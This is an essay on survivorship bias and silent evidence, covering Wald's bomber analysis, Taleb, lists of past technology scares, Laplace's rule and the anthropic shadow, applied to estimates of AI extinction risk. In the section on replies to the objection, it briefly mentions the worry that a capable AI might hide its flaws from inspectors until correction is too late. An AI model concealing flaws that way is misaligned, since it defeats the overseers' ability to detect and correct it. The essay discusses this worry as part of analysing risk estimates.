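# Survivorship bias and silent evidence in base rates for AI catastrophe

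## Wald's bombers and Taleb's cemetery: how missing failures distort a record

Survivorship bias is the error of treating cases that passed a filter as typical of all the cases that entered it. Someone who admires a town's old houses and concludes that builders used to be better makes this mistake, because the shoddy houses of the same age fell down long ago. The error matters for estimates of risk because the filter is often the danger being studied. Disasters remove ships, companies and species, and those that remain tend to look hardier than the original population.

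Arguments about AI run into the problem whenever they appeal to the past. People who doubt that AI could cause an extinction-level catastrophe often point out that earlier generations feared new technologies, that none of them destroyed humanity, and that our species has so far survived every other danger too. How much we can infer about AI from this record depends on how many cases there were and whether a failure would have left anything behind for us to count.

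### Base rates and updating

A base rate is how often an outcome has occurred in a class of comparable cases, and forecasters use it as a starting estimate for a new case. If 3 of the last 100 launches of a rocket failed, 3% is a sensible first guess at the chance that the next one will fail. The past launches are the reference class, which the forecaster has to choose. An analyst who groups AI with the loom, the telephone and the microwave oven has many cases and no extinctions. If the class includes only technologies that could kill most people on Earth, it has a handful of cases at best, and the absence of a disaster among so few is weak evidence of safety. Even if each of 20 such technologies had carried a 5% chance of ending humanity, there would have been a 36% chance that none of them did.

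To see how evidence should change an estimate, suppose a shipyard launches a new design of fishing boat. A buyer thinks it equally likely that the hull is sound and never sinks, or that it is flawed and has a 10% chance of sinking on each voyage, killing everyone aboard. The probability the buyer gives a hypothesis before seeing the evidence is the prior, here 50% for "flawed". The buyer picks one boat before its first voyage and follows it through ten voyages, all of them safe. The likelihood is the probability of that evidence if a given hypothesis is true, which is 1 for a sound hull and 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, for a flawed one. The buyer then multiplies each prior by its likelihood and divides by the total of the two products to get the posterior, the probability after taking the evidence into account. For "flawed" the posterior is 0.35/1.35, or about 26%, roughly half the prior.

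If the buyer instead asks a skipper on the quay how his ten voyages in such a boat went, he will say they went fine. Every ten-voyage skipper there would say the same, because the others drowned. The answer has a likelihood of 1 under both hypotheses, so the posterior stays at 50%. The harbourmaster's ledger would help much more. If it shows that 100 boats set out and only 35 are still afloat after ten voyages, the hull is flawed.

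### Wald's calculation

The best-known work on this problem dates from the Second World War. Abraham Wald was a mathematician in the Statistical Research Group, a team at Columbia University that worked on problems for the American military. Around 1943 he wrote eight memoranda on how to estimate a plane's chance of surviving a hit. He knew how many planes had been lost, but damage could be inspected only on those that came back. The Center for Naval Analyses, a research organisation serving the US Navy, published the memoranda in 1980 as *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors*.

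Wald assumed he knew how many planes went into combat and how many returned with each number of hits, but he knew nothing about the hits on the missing planes. Let a_i be the share of all planes that return with i hits, so that a₀ is the share that return untouched, and let q be the chance that a plane survives any given hit. In the simplest version, only enemy fire brings planes down, q is the same for every hit because earlier hits do not make a plane easier to destroy, and there are enough planes for luck to average out.

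The neatest of his derivations starts from an imaginary raid in which the enemy fires dummy bullets, which leave a mark and do no harm. Let b_i be the share of planes that would take exactly i hits in such a raid. With real bullets, a plane survives i hits with probability qⁱ, so a_i = b_i × qⁱ, and therefore b_i = a_i/qⁱ. Every plane that does not come home untouched must have taken at least one hit, which means that the b_i from one hit upwards add up to 1 − a₀. Hence:

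a₁/q + a₂/q² + a₃/q³ + … = 1 − a₀

The squadron's records contain every quantity in this equation except q, and only one value of q between 0 and 1 satisfies it. The sum stops at the largest number of hits on any returning plane because, Wald reasoned, if many planes had taken more hits than that, a few of them would have returned too.

His first example has 400 planes. Of these, 320 return with no hits, and 32, 20, 4, 2 and 2 return with one, two, three, four and five hits. The other 20 are missing. The equation becomes 0.08/q + 0.05/q² + 0.01/q³ + 0.005/q⁴ + 0.005/q⁵ = 0.20, and its solution is q ≈ 0.851, so a hit has about a 15% chance of bringing a plane down. The surviving planes have 102 hits between them, none of which brought a plane down, so an inspector who counted only those planes would estimate a base rate of zero losses per hit. Wald could also estimate that about 12 of the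 missing planes fell to the first hit, 5 to the second and 3 to later ones.

In a second example, a fifth of the planes fail to return instead of a twentieth, yet q is 0.87, almost the same as before. These planes were no more fragile, but they flew into much heavier fire. A loss rate depends on both exposure and vulnerability, so a low one may only mean that the planes met little fire.

Damage probably does accumulate, and Wald soon dropped the assumption that it doesn't. In another example, he let each hit reduce the chance of surviving the next one by between a tenth and a fifth. The data then give a range rather than a single answer. A plane's chance of surviving one hit lies between 84% and 97%, and its chance of surviving five lies between 9% and 15%. Fe (2022), in *Gone with the Planes*, sees this as an early case of what economists now call partial identification, in which a weaker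 assumption produces a range instead of a single number. Wald also allowed for small samples. For 500 planes with a similar pattern of damage, he calculated 95% confidence limits of 0.801 and 0.912 around an estimate of 0.850.

The fifth memorandum deals with separate parts of the plane, where knowing the number of departures is no longer enough. If a plane has two areas and every hole on the returning planes is in one of them, the enemy may never hit the other area, or every hit there may be fatal. Wald showed that an analyst cannot tell which is true from the returning planes alone. The analyst also needs to know beforehand how hits would fall on a plane if none of them were fatal, and Wald suggested getting this from the known dispersion of the guns or from a firing trial with dummy bullets. Let γ be the share of all hits that fall on a given part, and δ the share of the holes on returning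 planes that are in that part. The chance of surviving a hit there is then q × δ/γ, so a hit is more dangerous on parts where δ is small relative to γ.

Wald illustrated this with invented data for 400 planes, of which 359 return. He set γ to each part's share of the surface area and calculated q as 0.85.

| Part | Share of surface area | Share of holes on returning planes | Chance of surviving a hit there |
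|---|---|---|---|
| Engines | 26.9% | 19.3% | 61% |
| Fuselage | 34.6% | 38.6% | 95% |
| Fuel system | 15.4% | 15.4% | 85% |
| Everything else | 23.1% | 26.7% | 98% |

The fuselage has twice as many holes as the engines, 78 against 39, but a hit on the engines is nearly eight times as likely to be fatal. Wald also showed what can be estimated when nobody knows how the hits are distributed. He assumed that every other part was invulnerable and attributed all losses to the part in question. This gives a lower bound on the chance that a plane survives a hit to that part, though the bound is sometimes too low to be useful.

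### The documents and the legend

In the more dramatic popular version, officers bring Wald the damage reports and propose to armour the places with the most holes, and Wald tells them to armour the places with none. The Royal Institution's *How not to be wrong* gives roughly this version. The Dish's *The Bullet Holes That Didn't Matter* (2010), repeating an account by the blogger Kevin Drum, moves the episode to Britain's Royal Air Force.

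The mathematician Bill Casselman looked for evidence for the story about Wald and the bombers and found little. In *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, he cites Wald's memoranda and two short, rather vague passages in a memoir by W. Allen Wallis, who directed the Statistical Research Group. The memoranda are highly technical and contain no advice about armour. As Casselman understands Wallis, the group's policy was to answer the question it was asked and leave the decisions to the military.

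Casselman partly retracts this in a postscript. Wallis had also written a follow-up note in 1980, which the economics blog Conversable Economist quotes. Wallis recalled that the military was inclined to protect the parts that showed the most hits on returning planes, and that Wald assumed, "on good evidence", that hits in combat fell uniformly over the plane. The core of the story therefore comes from a witness, though he was writing almost four decades later. There is no witness account of the confrontation with the officers or the one-liner about where the armour should go.

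The familiar diagram of a bomber covered in dots was drawn after the war. According to the caption in War History Online's *Statistician Abraham Wald's Counterintuitive Insight Saved Lives*, the damage pattern is hypothetical, Wald's report had no illustrations, and the idea for the picture came from Cameron Moll in 2005.

Wald's papers were nearly lost. Wallis found a box of the group's leftover material when moving house and gave it to Phil DePoy of the Center for Naval Analyses, who told Casselman that only Wald's memoranda were worth saving. In a cover note to the reprint of Wald, DePoy wrote that analysts had since used the method on data from the Korean and Vietnam wars.

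Wald could calculate the chance that a plane survives a hit, q, because he knew how many planes had set out. The usual lesson of the story, to think about what is missing, is good advice but leaves this out. In his first example, 400 planes left and 380 returned. Without the first figure, the returning planes and their holes fit every value of q. If q is 1, 380 planes set out and none were lost. If q is 0.5, 592 set out and 212 were lost. To make separate estimates for each part of a plane, Wald also needed to know how hits are distributed across it, which the survivors could not have shown either.

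### Failures that nobody counted

Most records of success don't list everyone who tried. The former trader Nassim Nicholas Taleb uses the term "silent evidence" for the failures that a record leaves out because they left no witnesses or no trace. The eighth chapter of his book *The Black Swan* (2007) opens with a story from Cicero. Somebody shows Diagoras, who does not believe in the gods, painted tablets of worshippers who prayed and then survived a shipwreck. Diagoras asks where the pictures are of those who prayed and drowned. If enough sailors prayed, such tablets would exist whether or not prayer helped, so they are not evidence either way.

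Taleb finds the same fault in literary history. Critics explain Balzac's success by his realism and his insight into character, but the explanation works only if the forgotten novelists lacked these qualities. Nobody has read those novelists, because many of their manuscripts were never published and others were lost. Taleb calls this lost work a cemetery, and applies the idea to books on how to become a millionaire, whose authors study rich people and find courage, optimism and a taste for risk. Taleb argues that people who went bankrupt had plenty of all three, and that the difference between the groups is mostly luck. This goes further than his argument allows. If nobody has examined the failures, nobody knows how brave they were, so the claim that they resembled the winners is a guess, though it may well be a good one.

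Taleb shows how bad the distortion can get with a thought experiment in which a mixed population of rats receives rising doses of radiation. The weak ones die. The survivors are stronger on average than the original population, although the radiation has harmed every one of them, and an observer who never sees the dead rats may conclude that radiation is good for their health. As the dose gets deadlier, the survivors look fitter and fewer rats remain that could reveal the harm. The record is therefore most misleading where the danger is greatest, which makes extreme risks hard to estimate from experience.

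The chapter centers on Giacomo Casanova, the eighteenth-century adventurer, who recovered from one disaster after another and credited a lucky star. Taleb's explanation is that there have been so many adventurers that a few were bound to recover every time, and most of those who were ruined did not leave memoirs, as Casanova did in twelve volumes. Taleb proposes computing the odds from everyone who started, not from the winner. If a thousand people each play ten rounds of Russian roulette with one bullet in a six-shot revolver, spinning the cylinder before every pull, about 160 will survive. Their safety records will be perfect, but each will still face a one-in-six chance of death on the next pull.

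Taleb then applies the argument to humanity. Histories can be rosy or bleak, and because the bleak ones end in extinction, anyone around to write about the matter must be living in a rosy one. Taleb calls us "the surviving Casanovas" and argues that we shouldn't keep taking our ancestors' gambles just because they turned out well. This is persuasive as a warning, but Taleb overreaches in saying that if the bubonic plague had killed more people, we would not be here to ask why it didn't. That is true only of a plague that killed everybody. A plague 50% deadlier than the Black Death would still have left plenty of descendants to write its history, so the Black Death's actual toll is ordinary evidence about plagues. Only catastrophes that would have prevented our existence are necessarily absent from our past. Some researchers call this range the anthropic shadow, and they disagree about whether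 humanity is more like the boat the buyer picked in advance or the skipper on the quay.

Taleb's account applies much more widely than Wald's because it covers cases where nobody recorded who set out, but Wald's correction doesn't work without that record. Taleb describes the bias as "potentially quantifiable" if one takes both the dead and the living into account, and sometimes this is feasible. A publisher, for example, could count its rejected manuscripts. Where no count exists, Taleb simulates one by generating millions of artificial Casanovas on a computer and comparing the lucky ones with the whole cohort. Such a simulation can show that pure chance would produce a Casanova, but not how dangerous the real Casanova's life was, because the programmer chose the death rate.

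Prevented disasters are also missing from the record, and their absence distorts it in the opposite direction. In *On the Plumage of Birds*, the prologue to the same book, Taleb imagines a legislator whose law requiring locked, bulletproof cockpit doors takes effect on 10 September 2001 and prevents the next day's attacks. Nobody puts up a statue of the legislator, the airlines complain about the cost, and voters may well remove the legislator from office for wasting money on a danger that never appeared. A few years later, someone compiling a list of groundless fears could reasonably include the fear that hijackers would fly airliners into buildings.

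## Lists of past technology scares

The website Pessimists Archive collects old newspaper clippings in which people predicted that a new invention would ruin health, morals or society. Many of the predictions now look silly, and people who think fears about AI are overblown like to cite them. They argue that earlier generations' dire warnings about printing, trains, electricity and computers were wrong, so the warnings about AI are probably wrong too.

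The argument is strongest as a claim about how people react to new things. If people panic about every important invention, dangerous or not, then their alarm about AI is as uninformative as the skipper's report of ten safe voyages.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023), in *Why AI Will Save the World*, wrote that "every new technology that matters" had set off a moral panic, and cited Pessimists Archive as proof. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued similarly that June at the Munk Debate in Toronto on whether AI poses an existential threat. He said that Socrates opposed writing, that the Catholic Church opposed the printing press, and that people once thought passengers on a fast train would not be able to breathe. When his opponent Yoshua Bengio said that AI was unprecedented because it might design improved copies of itself, LeCun replied that "that very argument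 was made for computers".

Andreessen and LeCun both rely on more than history. Andreessen concedes that many technologies have had bad results and that a panic doesn't prove there is nothing to worry about. He dismisses the risk of extinction mainly because he thinks AI is mathematics and code, with no goals of its own. Before the debate, LeCun told The Hub (2023) that his main point was that people will engineer AI to be safe, as they did with turbojets.

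People still make this argument. In 2026, Andreessen's firm re-released a conversation about the essay, *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (a16z, 2023). In June of that year, Komninou made a milder version of the argument in *We've Been Here Before* (2026), starting with Socrates and continuing through the telegraph and the word processor. She grants that Socrates was not entirely wrong about memory and makes no claim about extinction.

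### How a technology gets onto the list

Lists of past technology scares are biased because they normally include only technologies that turned out to be safe. People who said airships were too dangerous for mass transport were right, so nobody cites airships as evidence that people worry too much.

Suppose people have given 100 serious warnings about new technologies, and that 70 proved false and 30 true. A list of the false ones would have 70 entries. If only 5 had proved false, the list would be shorter, but every entry would still be a false alarm. A reader can learn from such a list that false alarms happen. To work out how often they happen, the reader would also need the number of true warnings, just as Wald needed the number of planes that set out.

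Even a full count of past scares would not settle much about AI. Someone who gives AI a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe already expects nine in ten such warnings not to come true. If 30% had come true, that would be a higher rate than this person expects, and most people would respond to a fire alarm with that record.

The writer Alan Jacobs raised the survivorship objection in his notes on Andreessen's essay. He asked whether anyone has ever correctly predicted a bad outcome from a technology and, if so, where those people are in the Pessimists Archive.

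On his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander examined the argument that AI will turn out fine because people once worried about coffee and coffee turned out fine. He parodies it as claiming that AI is a fish because somebody once wrongly denied that halibut were fish. He then considers a more reasonable version, in which the coffee story is a reminder of many other needless panics. That would help only if needless panics were more common than dangers people ignored, such as tobacco and leaded petrol. Alexander thinks that nobody has shown this and that it may be impossible to show. How the example was chosen also matters. An advocate who looks for a false alarm is certain to find one, so the example should change nobody's mind, whereas a case drawn at random from everything people ever worried about would provide a little evidence.

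Alexander notes that his own side does the same thing. The AI researcher Stuart Russell likes to recall that Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear chain reactions less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how to produce one. The story is supposed to make people less sure that superintelligence is impossible, but it too is a single example that an advocate picked.

Another problem with the coffee story is that the worriers had a point. Kings feared that coffee houses would breed revolution, and people who met in them did help to organise the Glorious Revolution and the French Revolution. *The doomers were right*, a 2025 essay by algon33, extends this point to other common examples. Machines did put textile workers out of work, and books did make people worse at reciting epic poems. The essay also says that television and the internet destroyed people's ability to read complex works, which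 is much more debatable. Still, people who call an old warning "false" are often judging that the change was worth it, and those who gave the warning might have disagreed. Fewer of the warnings were right than the essay's title suggests, though. The one about breathing on trains was wrong, and the ones that came true were about lost jobs, changed habits and the overthrow of kings rather than human extinction.

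### Replies to the objection

The survivorship objection shows that a list of false alarms is poor evidence that most technologies are safe, but they may be safe all the same. A department store contains thousands of inventions that have never caused a massacre. However, that is a base rate for technologies in general, and the relevant class for AI may be technologies that many of their own developers consider dangerous.

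A better reply is that societies find dangers by trial and error and then fix them. Early engines caught fire, and builders learned to add firewalls and extinguishers. Turbojets, LeCun's example, became safe in this way after what he calls an enormous investment. He also told The Hub that governments and companies drop technologies they can't make safe, and gave the example of the nuclear-powered cars and rockets that people seriously considered in the 1950s. These examples show that people can respond sensibly to danger. They also show why the technologies around us make technology in general look safer than it has been, because engineers fixed many of the dangerous ones and others never came into use.

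Trial and error works only if people survive the errors. LeCun expects that they will with AI, because developers will build weaker systems first, run them in isolation and switch them off if they misbehave. People who fear extinction doubt that early failures will be visible enough, since a capable system might hide its flaws until it is too late to correct them. We can't settle this disagreement by looking at past technologies, because none of them could deceive an inspector.

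Defenders of the lists can also rightly say that the other side selects its cases. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* covers 14 well-known hazards, including radiation, asbestos and the CFCs that damage the ozone layer. Early warnings about them proved correct, but the editors were looking for neglected warnings. Ynetnews' *'Trust me, I'm an AI expert'* answers LeCun by citing experts who were certain their inventions were safe until people died. Such cases show that experts are sometimes wrong about safety, but they can't be used to estimate how often.

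### Counts with both outcomes

A set of warnings collected before their outcomes were known would help. Allan Mazur of Syracuse University came close to having one. He used 31 public controversies over health risks from 1948 to 1971, which Edward Lawless had compiled for a 1977 book. The verdict on many of them has changed since then, so Lawless could hardly have chosen them by their final outcome. The cases included asbestos, thalidomide, oral contraceptives and the flavouring MSG, according to RFF's notice for a talk by Mazur, *Does the Media Raise False Alarms About Technological Risks?* (2004).

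Mazur judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 mistaken, according to a review of his book *True Warnings and False Alarms*. That makes 58% valid, but with only 31 cases the margin of error is wide, roughly 40% to 75% if they were a random sample. The cases are also all health scares that became big enough for Lawless to notice. Still, even 40% is far above the zero that a reader of Pessimists Archive might expect.

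Mazur also looked for signs that could have distinguished true warnings from false ones at the time. Warnings that reached the press from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution were true more than twice as often as those from officials or campaigners. Warnings that appeared on their own were also true more often than those that came amid other scares, while hype made no difference. By these standards AI is a mixed case. Many of the people giving the warnings are leading researchers, but they often do so in open letters and interviews, at a time when alarm about AI is widespread. The signs are also unreliable. Rachel Carson's warning about the pesticide DDT, one of the most influential of the period, came from a writer outside any research institution, soon after a false alarm about cranberries and a true one about thalidomide.

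A larger study started instead with the false alarms. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter that the European Environment Agency published in 2013, Hansen and Tickner examined how often regulators act against dangers that don't exist. The chapter builds on *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, a 2007 paper by Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner. The researchers searched the literature, interviewed experts and found 88 cases that somebody had described as needless regulation. They then checked each case against the findings of international scientific panels or, failing those, national reviews and journal articles. They counted a case as a false positive only if regulators had acted and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the suspected risk did not exist.

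| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Evidence uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones and brain cancer |
| Alarm without regulation | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Removing the risk would create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False positive | 4 | Saccharin |

The other three false positives were food irradiation, a corn disease and the American swine flu programme of 1976. That year, twelve soldiers in New Jersey fell ill with a virus resembling the 1918 flu, and one died. The government set out to vaccinate the whole country against an epidemic that never came. It vaccinated 40 million people, some of whom died from the effects. Hansen and Tickner think the decision may still have been reasonable, given what scientists knew and how many people a repeat of the 1918 pandemic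 would have killed.

The nitrite case shows how a hazard that was successfully reduced can end up on a list of scares. Nitrites in cured meat prevent botulism, but in the 1970s scientists found that they can also form carcinogens. American regulators required producers to use less nitrite and add a compound that blocks the reaction, rather than banning nitrites. Within a year of the start of monitoring, nearly all bacon had no measurable amount of the carcinogens. Critics later put nitrites among the greatest unfounded scares of the age.

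Hansen and Tickner's data can't support their conclusion that false positives are rare compared with dangers that regulators missed. They sampled only alleged false alarms, so their count of 4 false positives in 88 cases measures how reliable claims of "false alarm" are, and is little evidence of how reliable warnings are. Their definition is also too narrow for the argument about AI, because it counts only alarms that regulators acted on. It excludes the fear that the MMR vaccine causes autism, for example, even though large studies found no link. If all 11 unregulated alarms and all 32 uncertain cases proved baseless, there would be 47 false alarms instead of 4.

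The number of real risks is also disputed. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that the earlier paper called many highly uncertain risks "real", for example by treating regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as measurements. Hansen and Tickner admit that other researchers might sort the cases differently.

The 88 alleged false alarms include the hole in the ozone layer, global warming, and the link between second-hand smoke and lung cancer. At least 28 of the 88 appear in one catalogue, the American Council on Science and Health's *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times* (1997). Hansen and Tickner accept two of those as false positives and classify six as real risks. The survivorship objection assumes that the alarms listed as false were in fact false, but some of them were about real risks.

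### No extinctions so far

Hardly any of these warnings were about the end of humanity. A closer precedent is "grey goo", the fear that self-copying nanomachines would escape and consume the living world. In the early 2000s, some campaigners expected the technology within about ten years and wanted a single international body to control all of it. Engineers never managed to build such machines. Sceptics can fairly cite this as an example of people overestimating how soon a dangerous technology would arrive, but it doesn't show that the machines would have been safe.

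A sceptic can also forget about warnings and simply observe that no technology has ever caused human extinction. No compiler could have left an extinction off this list, though the fact that we are here to count may bias it in another way. The eighteenth-century mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace found a rule for turning such a record into a probability. Let p be the unknown chance that a technology of a given kind causes extinction, and suppose that at the outset every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The likelihood of n technologies without an extinction is (1 − p)ⁿ. Updating on this gives a posterior density of (n + 1)(1 − p)ⁿ, and the average value of p is then

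1/(n + 2)

which is the probability for the next technology. It is about 1% for n = 100 and 0.01% for n = 10,000.

Before any technology has appeared, the rule gives 50%, which is far too high for the first stone axe. A less pessimistic forecaster might start at 1% and give that estimate as much weight as 100 observed cases. The formula then becomes 1/(n + 100). The table compares the two formulas for four reference classes, with sizes chosen only for illustration.

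| Reference class | n | Laplace's rule | Starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technologies that could kill most people | 3 | 20% | 0.97% |
| Inventions that transformed whole economies | 20 | 4.5% | 0.83% |
| Major inventions | 100 | 0.98% | 0.50% |
| All distinct products and processes | 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.01% |

Laplace's rule gives an estimate about 2,000 times higher for the top row than for the bottom one, although neither row contains any extinctions. An analyst can move down the table without learning anything about AI, just by splitting "electricity" into light bulbs, kettles and a few thousand other appliances. The estimate depends mostly on the starting assumption when the class is small, and on the count when it is large. But a large class is full of things like kettles, which nobody ever had reason to think could kill everyone. People did have reason to think this of nuclear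 weapons, which belong in the top row.

LeCun's case for putting AI in the same reference class as ordinary technologies, which he made to The Hub, is that people will build it deliberately and step by step, without the drive to dominate that evolution gave to baboons and humans. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made a fuller case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades because people and institutions take time to adopt new tools. They argue that this gives society time to adapt and keep control. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that people are already adopting AI very quickly, and that AI which automates its own development could advance inside a laboratory regardless of how quickly the rest of the economy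 adopts it.

The physicist Max Tegmark, who argued against LeCun in the Munk Debate, chose a different reference class, that of encounters between a more capable species and a less capable one. He told The Hub that humans have driven other species extinct, usually as a by-product of wanting something else, such as the land under a rainforest. Extinction is not unusual in this class. But the class contains only evolved animals. LeCun and Tegmark disagree about whether AI will behave like one, and each has chosen precedents that fit what he already believes.

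Professional forecasters split in much the same way. In a 2022 tournament on threats to humanity run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI specialist put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3%. The median "superforecaster", someone with an excellent record on shorter-range questions, said 0.38%. For a follow-up, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the institute had sceptical and worried forecasters debate for weeks. They ended almost as far apart as they began, with a median chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 of 0.12% among the sceptics and 20% among the worried group. The sceptics started from how rare such events are and wanted strong evidence before moving far from that. The worried group thought that agents more capable than people would be too new for the old frequencies to be much of a guide. Neither group used Laplace's rule to reach these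 figures, but it would give 0.12% after about 830 harmless precedents and 20% after three.

In 2025 the institute checked the tournament's short-range predictions. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and the specialists 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when it did. Reasoning from slow past progress had misled them on that question. But across the tournament, the people who predicted the near future best were neither more nor less worried about extinction than the rest.

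## Humanity's survival record and the anthropic shadow

Humanity has existed for at least 200,000 years and has survived ice ages, epidemics and enormous volcanic eruptions. That record is far longer than the history of any modern technology, but if we could only have observed a record of survival, however high the risk was, it is no evidence of safety.

### The plain calculation

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, first took humanity's survival record at face value. They assumed that natural dangers give humanity the same chance of extinction, μ, every year, so the probability of surviving 200,000 years is e^(−200,000μ). That probability is 82% if μ is 1 in a million, but about 1 in 485 million if μ is 1 in 10,000.

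"An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction" compares each possible annual extinction rate, μ, with a rate of 1 in 100 million, at which humanity would almost certainly have survived so far. The upper bound is the rate that makes survival ten times less likely than that. Setting the chance of surviving 200,000 years, e^(−200,000μ), to 0.1 gives μ = 2.3/200,000, or about 1 in 87,000 a year. For near certainty, the paper uses a factor of a million instead of ten, which gives 13.8/200,000, or about 1 in 14,000. If the count starts with the genus *Homo*, about 2 million years ago, the bound for a factor of ten falls to 1 in 870,000.

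These bounds come from likelihoods alone, so someone who started with a strong belief in a high rate could still partly hold it afterwards. But a weaker prior gives a result similar to the bounds. Laplace's rule, applied to 2,000 centuries without an extinction, gives a risk of 1/2,002, or 0.05%, for the next century, compared with about 0.11% a century for the bound of 1 in 87,000 a year.

The rate need not have been constant, because the same calculation limits its average over the whole period. But applying that limit to today assumes that the rate is no higher now than its past average.

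### The objection

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argued that records like this make us underestimate the danger. Let P be the probability that a catastrophe, such as a giant volcanic eruption, happened during some stretch of our past, and let Q be the probability that humans would survive it. We can be here today because there was no eruption, which has probability 1 − P, or because there was one and people lived through it, which has probability P × Q. Bayes's rule then gives:

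P(catastrophe | we exist) = PQ/(1 − P + PQ)

In their example, P is 0.5 and Q is 0.1. Imagine 1,000 Earths. Volcanoes erupt on 500 of them and kill everyone on 450, which leaves 50 inhabited Earths that have had an eruption and 500 that have not. Only 1 in 11 inhabited Earths has had an eruption, although the true chance was 1 in 2. The researchers conclude that the real probability is 5.5 times what the survivors would estimate. Ćirković (2007), in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem*, had already used the same formula and figures.

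The ratio grows without limit as Q approaches zero. If a type of catastrophe always kills everyone, no inhabited planet has one in its past, however common such catastrophes are. Ćirković and colleagues therefore say we should have "no confidence" in history-based estimates of such events.

In 1983 the physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees argued that particle accelerators could not trigger vacuum decay, a hypothetical event in which a bubble of altered space expands and destroys everything it reaches. Cosmic rays with far more energy than accelerator particles had been hitting the Earth and Moon for about 4.5 billion years, and both were still there. Ćirković and colleagues object that the anthropic shadow applies here, because vacuum decay would have left nobody to observe it.

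### Evidence that survivors could have lacked

Tegmark and Bostrom, who both support the same argument, had already found a way around the problem in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (2005). They argued that our survival does not rule out even a universe in which vacuum decay typically sterilises a region every 10,000 years, because we might live in a very lucky region. They therefore used the Earth's age as evidence, since it would probably have been different in such a universe.

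The Earth formed about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, when habitable planets had already been forming for billions of years. If vacuum decay were common, few regions would last long enough to form a planet as late as ours, and most observers would live on planets that formed earlier. Tegmark and Bostrom multiplied the rate of planet formation at each time t by e^(−t/τ), the chance that the region had survived until then, where τ is the average time between catastrophes in a region. They did not need to know how long intelligent life takes to evolve, because under their assumptions that affects early and late planets equally.

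If τ, the average time between catastrophes of this kind, were less than 2.5 billion years, fewer than 5% of observers would find that their planet had formed as late as ours. If it were less than 1.1 billion years, fewer than 0.1% would. These catastrophes therefore happen at most about once in a billion years. Nature produces the relevant collisions at least 1,000 times as often as accelerators do, which puts the yearly risk from accelerators below 1 in a trillion.

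Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how much the bias affects their own bounds. They supposed that early humans had to reach some stage, such as language or science, before they could study their past, and counted only the histories in which humans reached it. In their simplest model, humans are equally likely to reach it in any year. Even if reaching it would take billions of years on average, the bound of 1 in 14,000 loosens only to about 1 in 12,000, and the bound of 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 53,000.

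The bias stays small because species in a dangerous world have to make the breakthrough quickly, before they go extinct. If species typically last 1,000 years and the breakthrough typically takes a million, the few species that achieve it will do so after about 1,000 years on average. Their scientists would look back on a much shorter past than ours do.

The bias becomes severe only if early breakthroughs are practically impossible. If science takes exactly 200,000 years to develop, every scientist will look back on at least 200,000 years of human survival, even in a very dangerous world. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find such a fixed delay implausible. Anyone who thinks humanity survived against odds of hundreds of millions to one must also explain why science could not have arrived early through less extreme luck. The archaeological record also shows that the timing evidently wasn't fixed,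 since art and advanced tools appeared in Africa as early as 164,000 years ago but such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago.

Other species provide a further check, since most of them could have died out without preventing our existence. One of the higher estimates for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or about a 1 in 560,000 chance of extinction per year for each species. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years. Neither figure suggests that our species has survived for an extraordinarily long time.

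### Thomas's reply

The philosopher Teruji Thomas thinks the bias doesn't exist. *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas 2024) starts with an example about an ordinary coin and changes one detail at a time until the example is about a volcano.

Jacob flips a coin of unknown bias many times and gets heads in a fraction f of the flips. He should conclude that the chance of heads is close to f. His dog sometimes barks when it sees heads, but this time it stays silent throughout. If the dog has a probability q of staying silent each time it sees heads, the probability that it stays silent through k heads is qᵏ, whatever the coin's bias. Once Jacob has counted the heads, the silence therefore adds no information about the bias, and his estimate should still be f.

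The next example replaces heads with eruptions and barking with human extinction. Jill lives on Mars, where volcanoes on Earth cannot hurt her. She studies the Earth's geological record and finds eruptions in a fraction f of the periods, none of them fatal to humanity. She could have found that humanity on Earth had died out, so her evidence has no anthropic shadow, and Thomas argues that she should reason as Jacob did.

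Finally, Jack lives on Earth and knows everything Jill knows, including that both of them exist. The one difference is that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill. Thomas sees no reason why this difference should bear on how often volcanoes erupt, so Jack should also estimate f. Jack could not have discovered that everyone on Earth was dead, but what he ought to believe depends on the evidence he has, which is the same as Jill's.

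The formula behind the figure of 5.5 is correct, but the inference drawn from it is wrong. If Jack knew that eruptions had a 1 in 2 chance per period, he should expect to find them in only about 1 in 11 periods of his own past. It does not follow that the true chance is 1 in 2 if he finds them in 1 in 11.

Suppose Jack's record covers 11 periods and contains one eruption, which humanity survived. He compares a true chance of 1 in 11 with a true chance of 1 in 2, keeping Q at 0.1. Humanity would survive all 11 periods with probability 39% under the lower chance and 0.14% under the higher one, so its survival favours the lower chance by 281 to 1. Given that humanity survived, finding exactly one eruption favours the higher chance by 3.9 to 1. Together, the two pieces of evidence favour the lower chance by 72 to 1, the same ratio Jacob would get from one head in 11 flips. An analyst who considers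 only the 3.9 will think the danger is much greater than the record suggests. Thomas compares this to judging a medical test without asking how common the disease is.

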